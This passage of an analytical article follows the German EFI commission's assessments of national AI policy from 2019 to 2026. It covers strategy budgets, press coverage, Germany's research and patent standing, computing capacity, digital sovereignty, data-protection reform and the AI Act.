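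This measure was concrete and had a numerical target, but the target counted the wrong thing, since a company can attend a talk and change nothing. EFI had argued a year earlier that digital technology was spreading too slowly in Germany, and a useful target would have counted the companies that put AI to use. The federal government expected the first feedback from companies in spring 2020.

The plans for working with France were also vague, and EFI wanted details soon. It said Germany should not neglect Britain, which published more on AI than any other European country. It suggested the European Molecular Biology Laboratory as a model. Because that laboratory is based on an agreement between governments and not on EU membership, Britain could join a similar AI laboratory even after leaving the EU.

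The German government said in February 2019 that it was still agreeing on topics and a timetable with France. It also mentioned plans for joint research clusters, some on the environment. When the FDP asked in January 2020 which European clusters existed, the government named two innovation competitions but no clusters.

### How much of the 3 billion euros was new?

In his speech, Harhoff cited recent news that the government would take most of the 3 billion from elsewhere in the budget. He asked where the other 2.5 billion would come from if only 500 million was new, and whether the government could simply stop the projects it was already funding. He warned that the strategy might begin to look like a Potemkin village.

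The budget figures explain his suspicion. The 500 million in the 2019 budget was split into 50 million to spend that year and 450 million in commitments for later years. Ministries could not use any of it until they had agreed on an overall plan. They had about 92 million more for AI in their own 2019 budgets. The federal government told the Greens that it could not yet break down the 3 billion by year, or into new and existing measures. It also said that the total would include money meant for its general 3.5 percent target for research spending.

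A year later, the government reported another 508 million in the 2020 budget. If both sums count as new, the total was about 1 billion, twice Harhoff's figure but only a third of the promise. The government said it could reach 3 billion for 2018 to 2025 with the help of general research money. Because that period began in the year the strategy was adopted, the 3 billion may have included some spending that was already under way.

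Spending later grew. In the parliamentary term that began in 2021, the research ministry alone had an AI budget of more than 1.6 billion euros, according to the federal government. This makes the original promise look less empty than Harhoff feared, but it does not show how much of the money would have gone to AI research without the strategy.

### "Prediction machines"

Harhoff gave his speech at the Forschungsgipfel, a yearly meeting that EFI organises with the Stifterverband and the national academy Leopoldina (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2019). He wanted a more sober debate and borrowed the term "prediction machines" for AI systems from the Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. He said such machines turn large amounts of data into reliable forecasts but cannot judge complex situations and remain far from human intelligence.

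The economic argument that comes with the term is that AI makes predictions cheaper, so people use more of them, and whatever complements a prediction becomes more valuable. For example, if a machine can identify which patients probably have a disease, demand rises for doctors who can decide what to do about it.

Harhoff also repeated EFI's view that there was, as of 2019, no scientific basis for expecting a catastrophe in the labour market, though he added that it was hard to predict what would happen. He expected the amount and kind of work to change. Following the economists Goldin and Katz, he saw a race between technology and education, and thought that how well workers coped would depend largely on schools and training.

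Harhoff's remarks on the limits of AI are now out of date. He told *Die Welt* that a system needed millions of animal pictures to tell a cat from a giraffe, and hoped that basic research would bring this down to about ten per species. Today's models can learn many new tasks from a few examples or a written instruction, though their initial training takes enormous amounts of data. General-purpose models also write software, carry out long tasks on their own and prove new mathematical theorems. These advances weaken the economic argument that cheaper predictions make human judgement more valuable, which holds only as long as machines cannot supply the judgement too.

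Harhoff cited a study that expected AI to add about 10 percent to German output by 2030, or some 400 billion euros, but said that no exact estimates existed. EFI was more cautious in its report, noting that such figures came from consulting firms because reliable research was not yet available.

In the interview, Harhoff said that machine learning was prone to bias and unwanted side effects, so Germany had to think about how to certify AI applications and test them before use. In January 2020, the government told the FDP that it did not intend to create a federal AI institute and had no concrete plans for an "algorithm TÜV", named after the organisations that inspect German cars. The new observatory was to work out possible models.

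Harhoff thought ethics alone was not enough. He considered a country that led the world in AI ethics but lacked technical ability as questionable as one that led in the technology but ignored privacy. One practical reason to agree with him is that an authority that wants to test a system for bias needs people who understand how it works, and companies will be competing for the same people.

### Why compare Europe and not Germany?

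Harhoff thought that only Europe as a whole could sensibly be compared with the United States and China, and that the EU countries together had a good to very good starting position. In his view, Germany could not be expected to match the resources of a country four or ten times its size, and the important contributions of some German scientists did not make it a leader.

When the Greens asked why so few researchers from Germany appeared at the leading AI conferences, the federal government replied that American conferences favoured Americans. It cited a 2018 count in which 28 percent of all peer-reviewed AI articles came from Europe, 21 percent from China and 17 percent from the United States.

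Europe produced a lot of research but was weaker at the highest level. In EFI's earlier count, researchers in the United States had written almost half of the papers at the most important conferences. A preference for Americans might explain part of this lead, but American papers were also cited more often than German ones.

EFI also cautioned that adding up the EU countries made sense only if researchers and companies could work across borders without friction, which they could not. The European comparison therefore showed what Europe might achieve with closer cooperation, one of the points on which EFI found the strategy vague.

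### Carbon taxes in the headlines

The press focused more on other parts of the 2019 report. Of the 24 items in the institute's press review, eight have energy or carbon in the headline, four have the digitalization of universities, and none has AI. Harhoff's own institute chose the items, but they include articles from the main national newspapers as well as regional papers and news agencies.

Harhoff contributed to this emphasis. When *Die Welt* asked him for the most urgent task, he named the switch to clean energy and said that Germany's credibility was at stake. A carbon tax would also raise the price of petrol and heating oil, and the governing parties disagreed about it, so it made a more obvious headline than an AI strategy without milestones.

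Several newspapers covered AI further down in their articles. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* of 28 February 2019 reported that the strategy lacked an analysis of strengths and weaknesses, and linked Germany's long attachment to symbolic AI to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The *Handelsblatt* wrote the same day that EFI apparently liked only the 3 billion euros, although EFI had also praised the ministries' joint work and the attention to ethics. The education journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda called EFI's criticism "pretty fierce" and recalled his own earlier warning against window-dressing.

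In a *Die Welt* commentary on 28 February titled "Wir hinken hinterher" ("We are lagging behind"), Ulf Poschardt wrote that "vague" was a cautious word. He used the report to attack generous pensions and organisations he considered hostile to progress. EFI made neither criticism in its chapter on AI, where it did not mention pensions and praised the strategy's attention to social questions.

Ferdinand Knauß of the *Wirtschaftswoche* wrote on 27 February that EFI nearly always told the government it was doing the right things, but not consistently and not enough. That is a fair description of the AI chapter, and it may help explain why journalists looked for news elsewhere.

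The politicians quoted in the press review also mostly talked about other subjects. Anna Christmann of the Greens, one of the members who had questioned the government about its AI strategy, praised the chapter on energy. Thomas Sattelberger of the FDP commented on EFI's criticism of the national research foundation. Chancellor Merkel said the tax credit for research now looked "really good" after years of delay.

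In its press release of 27 February, the research ministry said that EFI welcomed the importance the government attached to AI and had made recommendations for developing the AI strategy further. The ministry did not mention that EFI had found the strategy vague.

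## How have the reports since Harhoff's chairmanship treated AI?

EFI has devoted two chapters to AI since Harhoff left, in its 2024 and 2026 reports. Both times it found Germany behind the leading countries. By 2026 its main concerns were computing power, data protection law and dependence on American suppliers, which had received little attention in its 2018 chapter on autonomous systems.

Uwe Cantner, an economist in Jena, had been a member since December 2015 and became chairman in May 2019, according to EFI. Irene Bertschek succeeded him in August 2025. The members elected her unanimously, with Carolin Häussler of the University of Passau as her deputy (EFI 2025). Bertschek heads the research unit on the digital economy at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, so the commission's chair is now a specialist in digitalization. When she took over, she told the *Handelsblatt* that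 Germany had a solid base in AI research but that other countries were taking the lead, according to osna.fm's *Germany Focuses on Tech & Digitalization to Reduce Reliance*.

Under Cantner, the commission at first approached AI through related subjects, namely cybersecurity in 2020 and key technologies in 2022. Weber, Dachs and colleagues (2026) write in *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* that the commission's 2022 report found Germany and Europe behind in many of these technologies, and furthest behind in digital ones. By their summary, the 2024 chapter on AI found that Germany and the EU were not in the world's leading group and risked falling further behind. According to IBB Netzwerk's *EFI-Jahresbericht 2025* (2025), the 2025 report returned to digitalization more generally and treated it, together with decarbonization, as a driver of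 structural change in the economy.

Cantner's main complaint in 2024 was about research policy as a whole. "We lack a narrative on what the future should look like", he said in *To-do list for the German federal government*, published in VDE dialog, a trade magazine for engineers. In 2019 the commission had demanded milestones and indicators, which are easier to check than a narrative.

### What AI needs

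EFI's 2026 chapter, *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa*, starts with a diagram of what a country needs to develop and use AI. Data centres need chips, other hardware, software, electricity and buildings. General data, such as ordinary text and images, go into foundation models, the large models that others build on. Specialised data and knowledge of a particular field go into models for narrower purposes, such as reading medical scans. Every part needs skilled staff and capital, and regulation applies throughout. If these parts work together, a country gains economic growth, social progress and digital sovereignty.

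The parts depend on each other, so strength in one does not make up for a gap in another. A university group with a good idea for a new model still needs chips to train it and data that the group may legally use. It will probably depend for chips on Nvidia, which has an estimated share of over 80 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips commonly used for AI. Many AI tools are also written to work best with Nvidia's own programming platform, which does not run on rival chips, so a group that changes suppliers may also have to change its software.

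The diagram does not rank the parts. The commission reports that many experts consider the lack of data Europe's biggest obstacle, ahead of computing power, but its advice on data centres is much longer than its advice on data. Skilled staff get the least attention. In 2018 the commission traced the shortage of IT specialists to primary school. In the 2026 AI chapter, its only concrete proposal for attracting them is to change how Germany taxes employees' shares in start-ups.

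### Better at research than at products

For its country comparison, the commission relied heavily on Weber and colleagues, a team from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) and the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research. They counted publications, patents and companies, looked at the performance of machine learning models, and reviewed EU policy and regulation. They also compared national AI policies through case studies and analyzed Germany's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and risks.

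Weber and colleagues divided AI into 18 fields of research and innovation because totals can mislead. For example, China has for years published the most AI papers overall, but the United States leads in both the number and the relevance of papers on natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots. The commission had no influence on the text of the study, but Fraunhofer has a stake in the subject because two of its other institutes helped develop Teuken-7B, one of the publicly funded European models that the commission discusses.

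Researchers in Germany published 14,415 papers on AI in 2024, more than researchers in any other EU country but fewer than those in China, the United States, India and Britain. About 13 percent of the German papers were on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, compared with 17 percent in the United States and 9 percent in China. These figures don't measure the quality of the papers. Germany was further behind the United States in the commission's 2018 count of conference papers, which used a stricter standard.

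Germany does less well in patents. It had 1,709 transnational AI patent applications in 2020–2022, well behind the United States and China and also behind Japan and South Korea. Most came from large companies such as Siemens, Bosch and Volkswagen. China's position has changed more. In the commission's 2018 figures, it had few transnational patents on autonomous vehicles. That is a different field from AI, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but China now does very well even on a measure that excludes purely domestic patents.

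Germany is weakest in AI models. From 2023 to 2025, the EU produced 24 models that the research organisation Epoch AI considers notable, eleven of them from France and nine from Germany. The United States produced by far the most, and China produced clearly more than the EU. Most of the German models came from research institutions, which often worked with American partners but never with organisations from other EU countries. The commission judged Germany and the EU capable in research, mediocre in patented inventions and comparatively poor at developing innovative products.

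Spending fits this pattern. The commission used OECD estimates for 2023, which put German spending on AI at 22.1 billion euros, 49 percent of it for research and development. Dividing each total by type of spending gives these shares of gross domestic product:

| | Research and development | Data and equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.26% | 0.27% | 0.53% |
| EU | 0.19% | 0.56% | 0.75% |
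| United States | 0.35% | 0.87% | 1.22% |

Relative to the size of its economy, Germany spends about three quarters as much as the United States on AI research, and more than the EU average. It spends less than a third as much as the United States on data and equipment. The commission thought the American lead had grown further in 2025.

The evidence on the use of AI is more favourable to Germany. The share of German companies with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 11.6 percent in 2023 to 26.0 percent in 2025. That put Germany eighth in the EU, behind Denmark with 42.0 percent but above the EU average for small, medium-sized and large companies. The survey does not distinguish companies where an employee occasionally uses a chatbot from companies where AI agents process orders. It also covers only EU countries, so it cannot show whether German companies use AI less than American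 ones. The commission's claim that Germany lags in turning AI into economic value is plausible, but the commission has much stronger evidence that Germany lags in developing models.

In 2018 the commission asked mainly for more basic research and stronger AI centres. In 2026 only one of its five groups of recommendations is about research, and half of that group concerns access to data. The others deal with European policy, infrastructure, the public sector and start-ups. EFI titled its press release *Künstliche Intelligenz muss in die Anwendung kommen* (2026), or "AI must be put to use", but none of the five groups is about established companies that want to adopt AI. In the AI chapter of its *Gutachten 2026* (2026), EFI describes existing advice centres for such companies and suggests that the European ones should give more help with regulation. A separate chapter covers innovation in medium-sized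 companies.

In 2019, the commission asked for indicators and independent monitoring of the federal AI strategy. The strategy's budget for 2018 to 2025 eventually came to about 5 billion euros, but by the end of 2024 the government had used only 2.8 billion for concrete projects. According to the commission, there was still no reliable evaluation of what this money had achieved.

### Data centres and a European policy

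The commission measured computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Publicly documented large data centres in Germany had about 26,000 units in 2025. The European supercomputer site in Jülich has around 24,000, so this one public facility probably accounts for nearly all of the German figure. The United States had about six times as much capacity as China, and both were far ahead of any European country. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's large data centres, and the commission warned against reading them as exact totals.

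Because Germany's computing capacity is mostly public, EU state aid rules allow companies to use it only for early-stage work, before there is a product to sell. Private companies that want to build their own data centres face high electricity prices, slow permits and a wait of up to seven years for a grid connection. The commission wanted faster approvals, bigger power grids and a way for companies to use publicly funded computers commercially.

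It was sceptical about the European Commission's plan for five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 H100 units each. One such plant would have almost four times the capacity documented for Germany. It would cost 3 to 5 billion euros. The EU and its member states would pay up to 35 percent of the initial investment, or at most about 1.75 billion euros per plant, in return for computing time. The operators would pay the rest of the investment and the running costs. Because the chips last only three to five years, the operators might need more subsidies to replace them.

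Demand is also uncertain. In the United States, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta use most of the large AI data centres, and the EFI commission saw no European counterpart. Many customers of a gigafactory would have little experience with AI and would need software and advice as well as chips. EFI therefore recommended building the plants in stages, choosing sites on economic grounds and monitoring who uses them and for what. This is sensible advice, though choosing sites on economic grounds may not favour Germany, since France and the Nordic countries have cheaper electricity.

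EFI's own target was for the EU to provide 10 to 15 percent of the world's computing capacity within five years. Under Harhoff, the commission had insisted that goals be verifiable. The target has a number and a deadline, but it would be hard to check while the available data omit most of the world's large data centres.

The commission had already favoured a European approach under Harhoff. In 2026 it went further and asked member states to put aside their own national interests and accept competition within Europe. It recommended that Germany work especially closely with France, and that the EU join Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in building a third centre of AI besides the United States and China. For start-ups, it wanted a "28th regime", a single set of company rules that firms could choose instead of the 27 national ones.

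Limited funding is another reason for a European approach. EU investors put 13.1 billion dollars of venture capital into AI in 2025, compared with 119.8 billion from American investors and 19.4 billion from British ones. The commission attributed the gap partly to divided capital markets and restrictive investment rules for insurers, and hoped that a European capital market union would help.

Digital sovereignty had become much more important to the commission by 2026. The commission defined it as a country's ability to develop key technologies or buy them without one-sided dependence, so a country does not have to make everything itself. The commission cited a case from May 2025 in which, by its account, Microsoft blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor under pressure from the American government. Europe has some leverage, because chipmakers need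 machines from the Dutch company ASML and optics from Zeiss in Germany.

German public offices can remain dependent on American technology even when their data is stored in Europe. In autumn 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced a partnership to offer AI to these offices through a cloud service called Delos. The data would be in the EU, but American authorities could still gain access under an American law that applies because the service uses Microsoft technology. The EFI commission advised accepting such dependence for a time where it is unavoidable, while working to reduce it. This lets offices use AI before European products are good enough. But the dependence can easily become permanent, since every office that builds its work around an American system makes a later change more expensive.

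To reduce the dependence, the commission wanted European companies to develop an open-source foundation model together, with public funding and with the EU and its member states as permanent "anchor customers". Foundation models soon become outdated, and a reliable buyer would make it easier to keep improving this one. But a permanent buyer also puts less pressure on the companies to make the model good. Elsewhere in the chapter, the commission warned that public use of European AI must not protect its suppliers from competition, but it did not explain how to avoid this with the joint model.

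### From opening up data to loosening data protection

In 2018 the commission wanted competition authorities to open up data that dominant companies kept to themselves. In 2026 it saw the law as the main problem and wanted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which it had welcomed in 2016, to be changed.

The GDPR forbids the use of personal data without a specific legal ground. The commission proposed the opposite rule for generative AI, that developers could use data as long as they did not misuse them. It reported that legal concerns had delayed some foundation models from German research by several months, and that the researchers could in the end release them only for research, not for commercial use. It did not say how many such cases there were, so it is hard to judge how common they are.

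The commission found it "downright absurd" that American companies successfully sell models in Europe that they trained without following the GDPR. The complaint is fair, but Europe could respond either by loosening the rules for its own developers or by enforcing them against everyone who sells there. The commission recommended only the first. Its proposal would make training easier but shift a burden onto the people whose data are used, who would often discover misuse only after the model was finished.

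A manufacturer may need other companies' industrial data to train a good model, but those companies want to protect their trade secrets. In a Bitkom survey in April 2025, 9 percent of companies used shared "data spaces" and another 40 percent were considering them. The commission favoured trustees who manage data for several companies, and technical solutions such as federated learning, in which each company trains the model separately and shares only the resulting parameters. It also repeated its earlier call for public offices to open up their data.

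On regulation generally, EFI first asked for rules and later asked for simpler ones. In 2018 it wanted parliament to work out principles for autonomous systems, and in 2019 Harhoff wanted Germany to think about testing and certification. The EU has since passed the AI Act, and in 2026 EFI complained that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply with it. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed linking the obligations for high-risk AI systems to the availability of these standards. EFI wanted the German government to push for further simplification. It mentioned critics who feared that the proposal would weaken civil rights, but did not say whether it agreed with them.

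### How much do the reports say about risk and safety?

The 2026 chapter says little about the risks of AI itself. The commission names the labour market, international dependence and ethics as challenges at the beginning, but gives only dependence its own section. It mostly uses "security" to mean cybersecurity, the protection of infrastructure and reliable access to technology. It cites Holocaust denial by Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, as an example of how foreign AI can threaten European values. It also raises data protection and dependence on a foreign supplier as concerns about police use of software from the American company Palantir.

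In 2018 the commission considered general AI out of reach for the foreseeable future. It has since reported that some researchers expect general AI around 2040, and others sooner, and that experts expect such systems to bring some countries much greater economic and military advantages. But none of its 2026 recommendations on AI deals with general AI, testing models for dangerous abilities or keeping AI agents under human control. In 2018 it had at least asked for principles on controlling autonomous systems.

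This chapter gives the government very little advice on AI safety. That does not mean the commission considers these risks small. Its task is to advise on research and innovation, and it describes the AI Act and the planned German supervisory authorities at some length. It also asks whether these authorities will have enough staff.

### Reactions in 2026

The commission gave the report to Chancellor Friedrich Merz on 11 February 2026. osna.fm's *EFI Commission Urges Chancellor to Boost AI, Strengthen Knowledge Transfer*, which covered the handover, put AI first, unlike the headlines of 2019. Bertschek told reporters that the United States and China were far ahead, but added, "We cannot afford to give up or retreat from the race".

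The Social Democrats, who govern with Merz's Christian Democrats, saw the report as support for their policies. Their parliamentary group, the SPD-Fraktion, stated in the subtitle of *EFI-Gutachten 2026* (2026) that the report confirmed the government's course on innovation. Holger Mann, the member responsible for the subject, acknowledged that the commission wanted more momentum in the use of AI. The research ministry had been similarly selective in 2019.

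In October 2026, the federal government answered a parliamentary question about EFI's role without committing itself to anything. It said that the commission makes an important contribution to developing evidence-based research and innovation policy (Deutscher Bundestag, *Die Rolle der EFI für deutsche Forschungspolitik*, 2026).

Some government measures match the commission's advice, but some of them came before it. Germany is contributing one billion euros to a project in which 13 EU countries are developing AI models for industry, but the project began in November 2025, three months before the report. In its programme for key technologies, the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the government had already planned about 1.5 billion euros for AI and a rule allowing public offices to buy innovative services worth up to 100,000 euros directly from start-ups. The commission only asked the offices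 to use that rule more often.

The government's October 2026 partnership with Nvidia came after the report. It fits the advice to accept dependence where there is no alternative, but it ties Germany more closely to the company whose dominance the commission considered especially critical. To follow the other half of the advice, the government would also have to help European suppliers become a realistic alternative.
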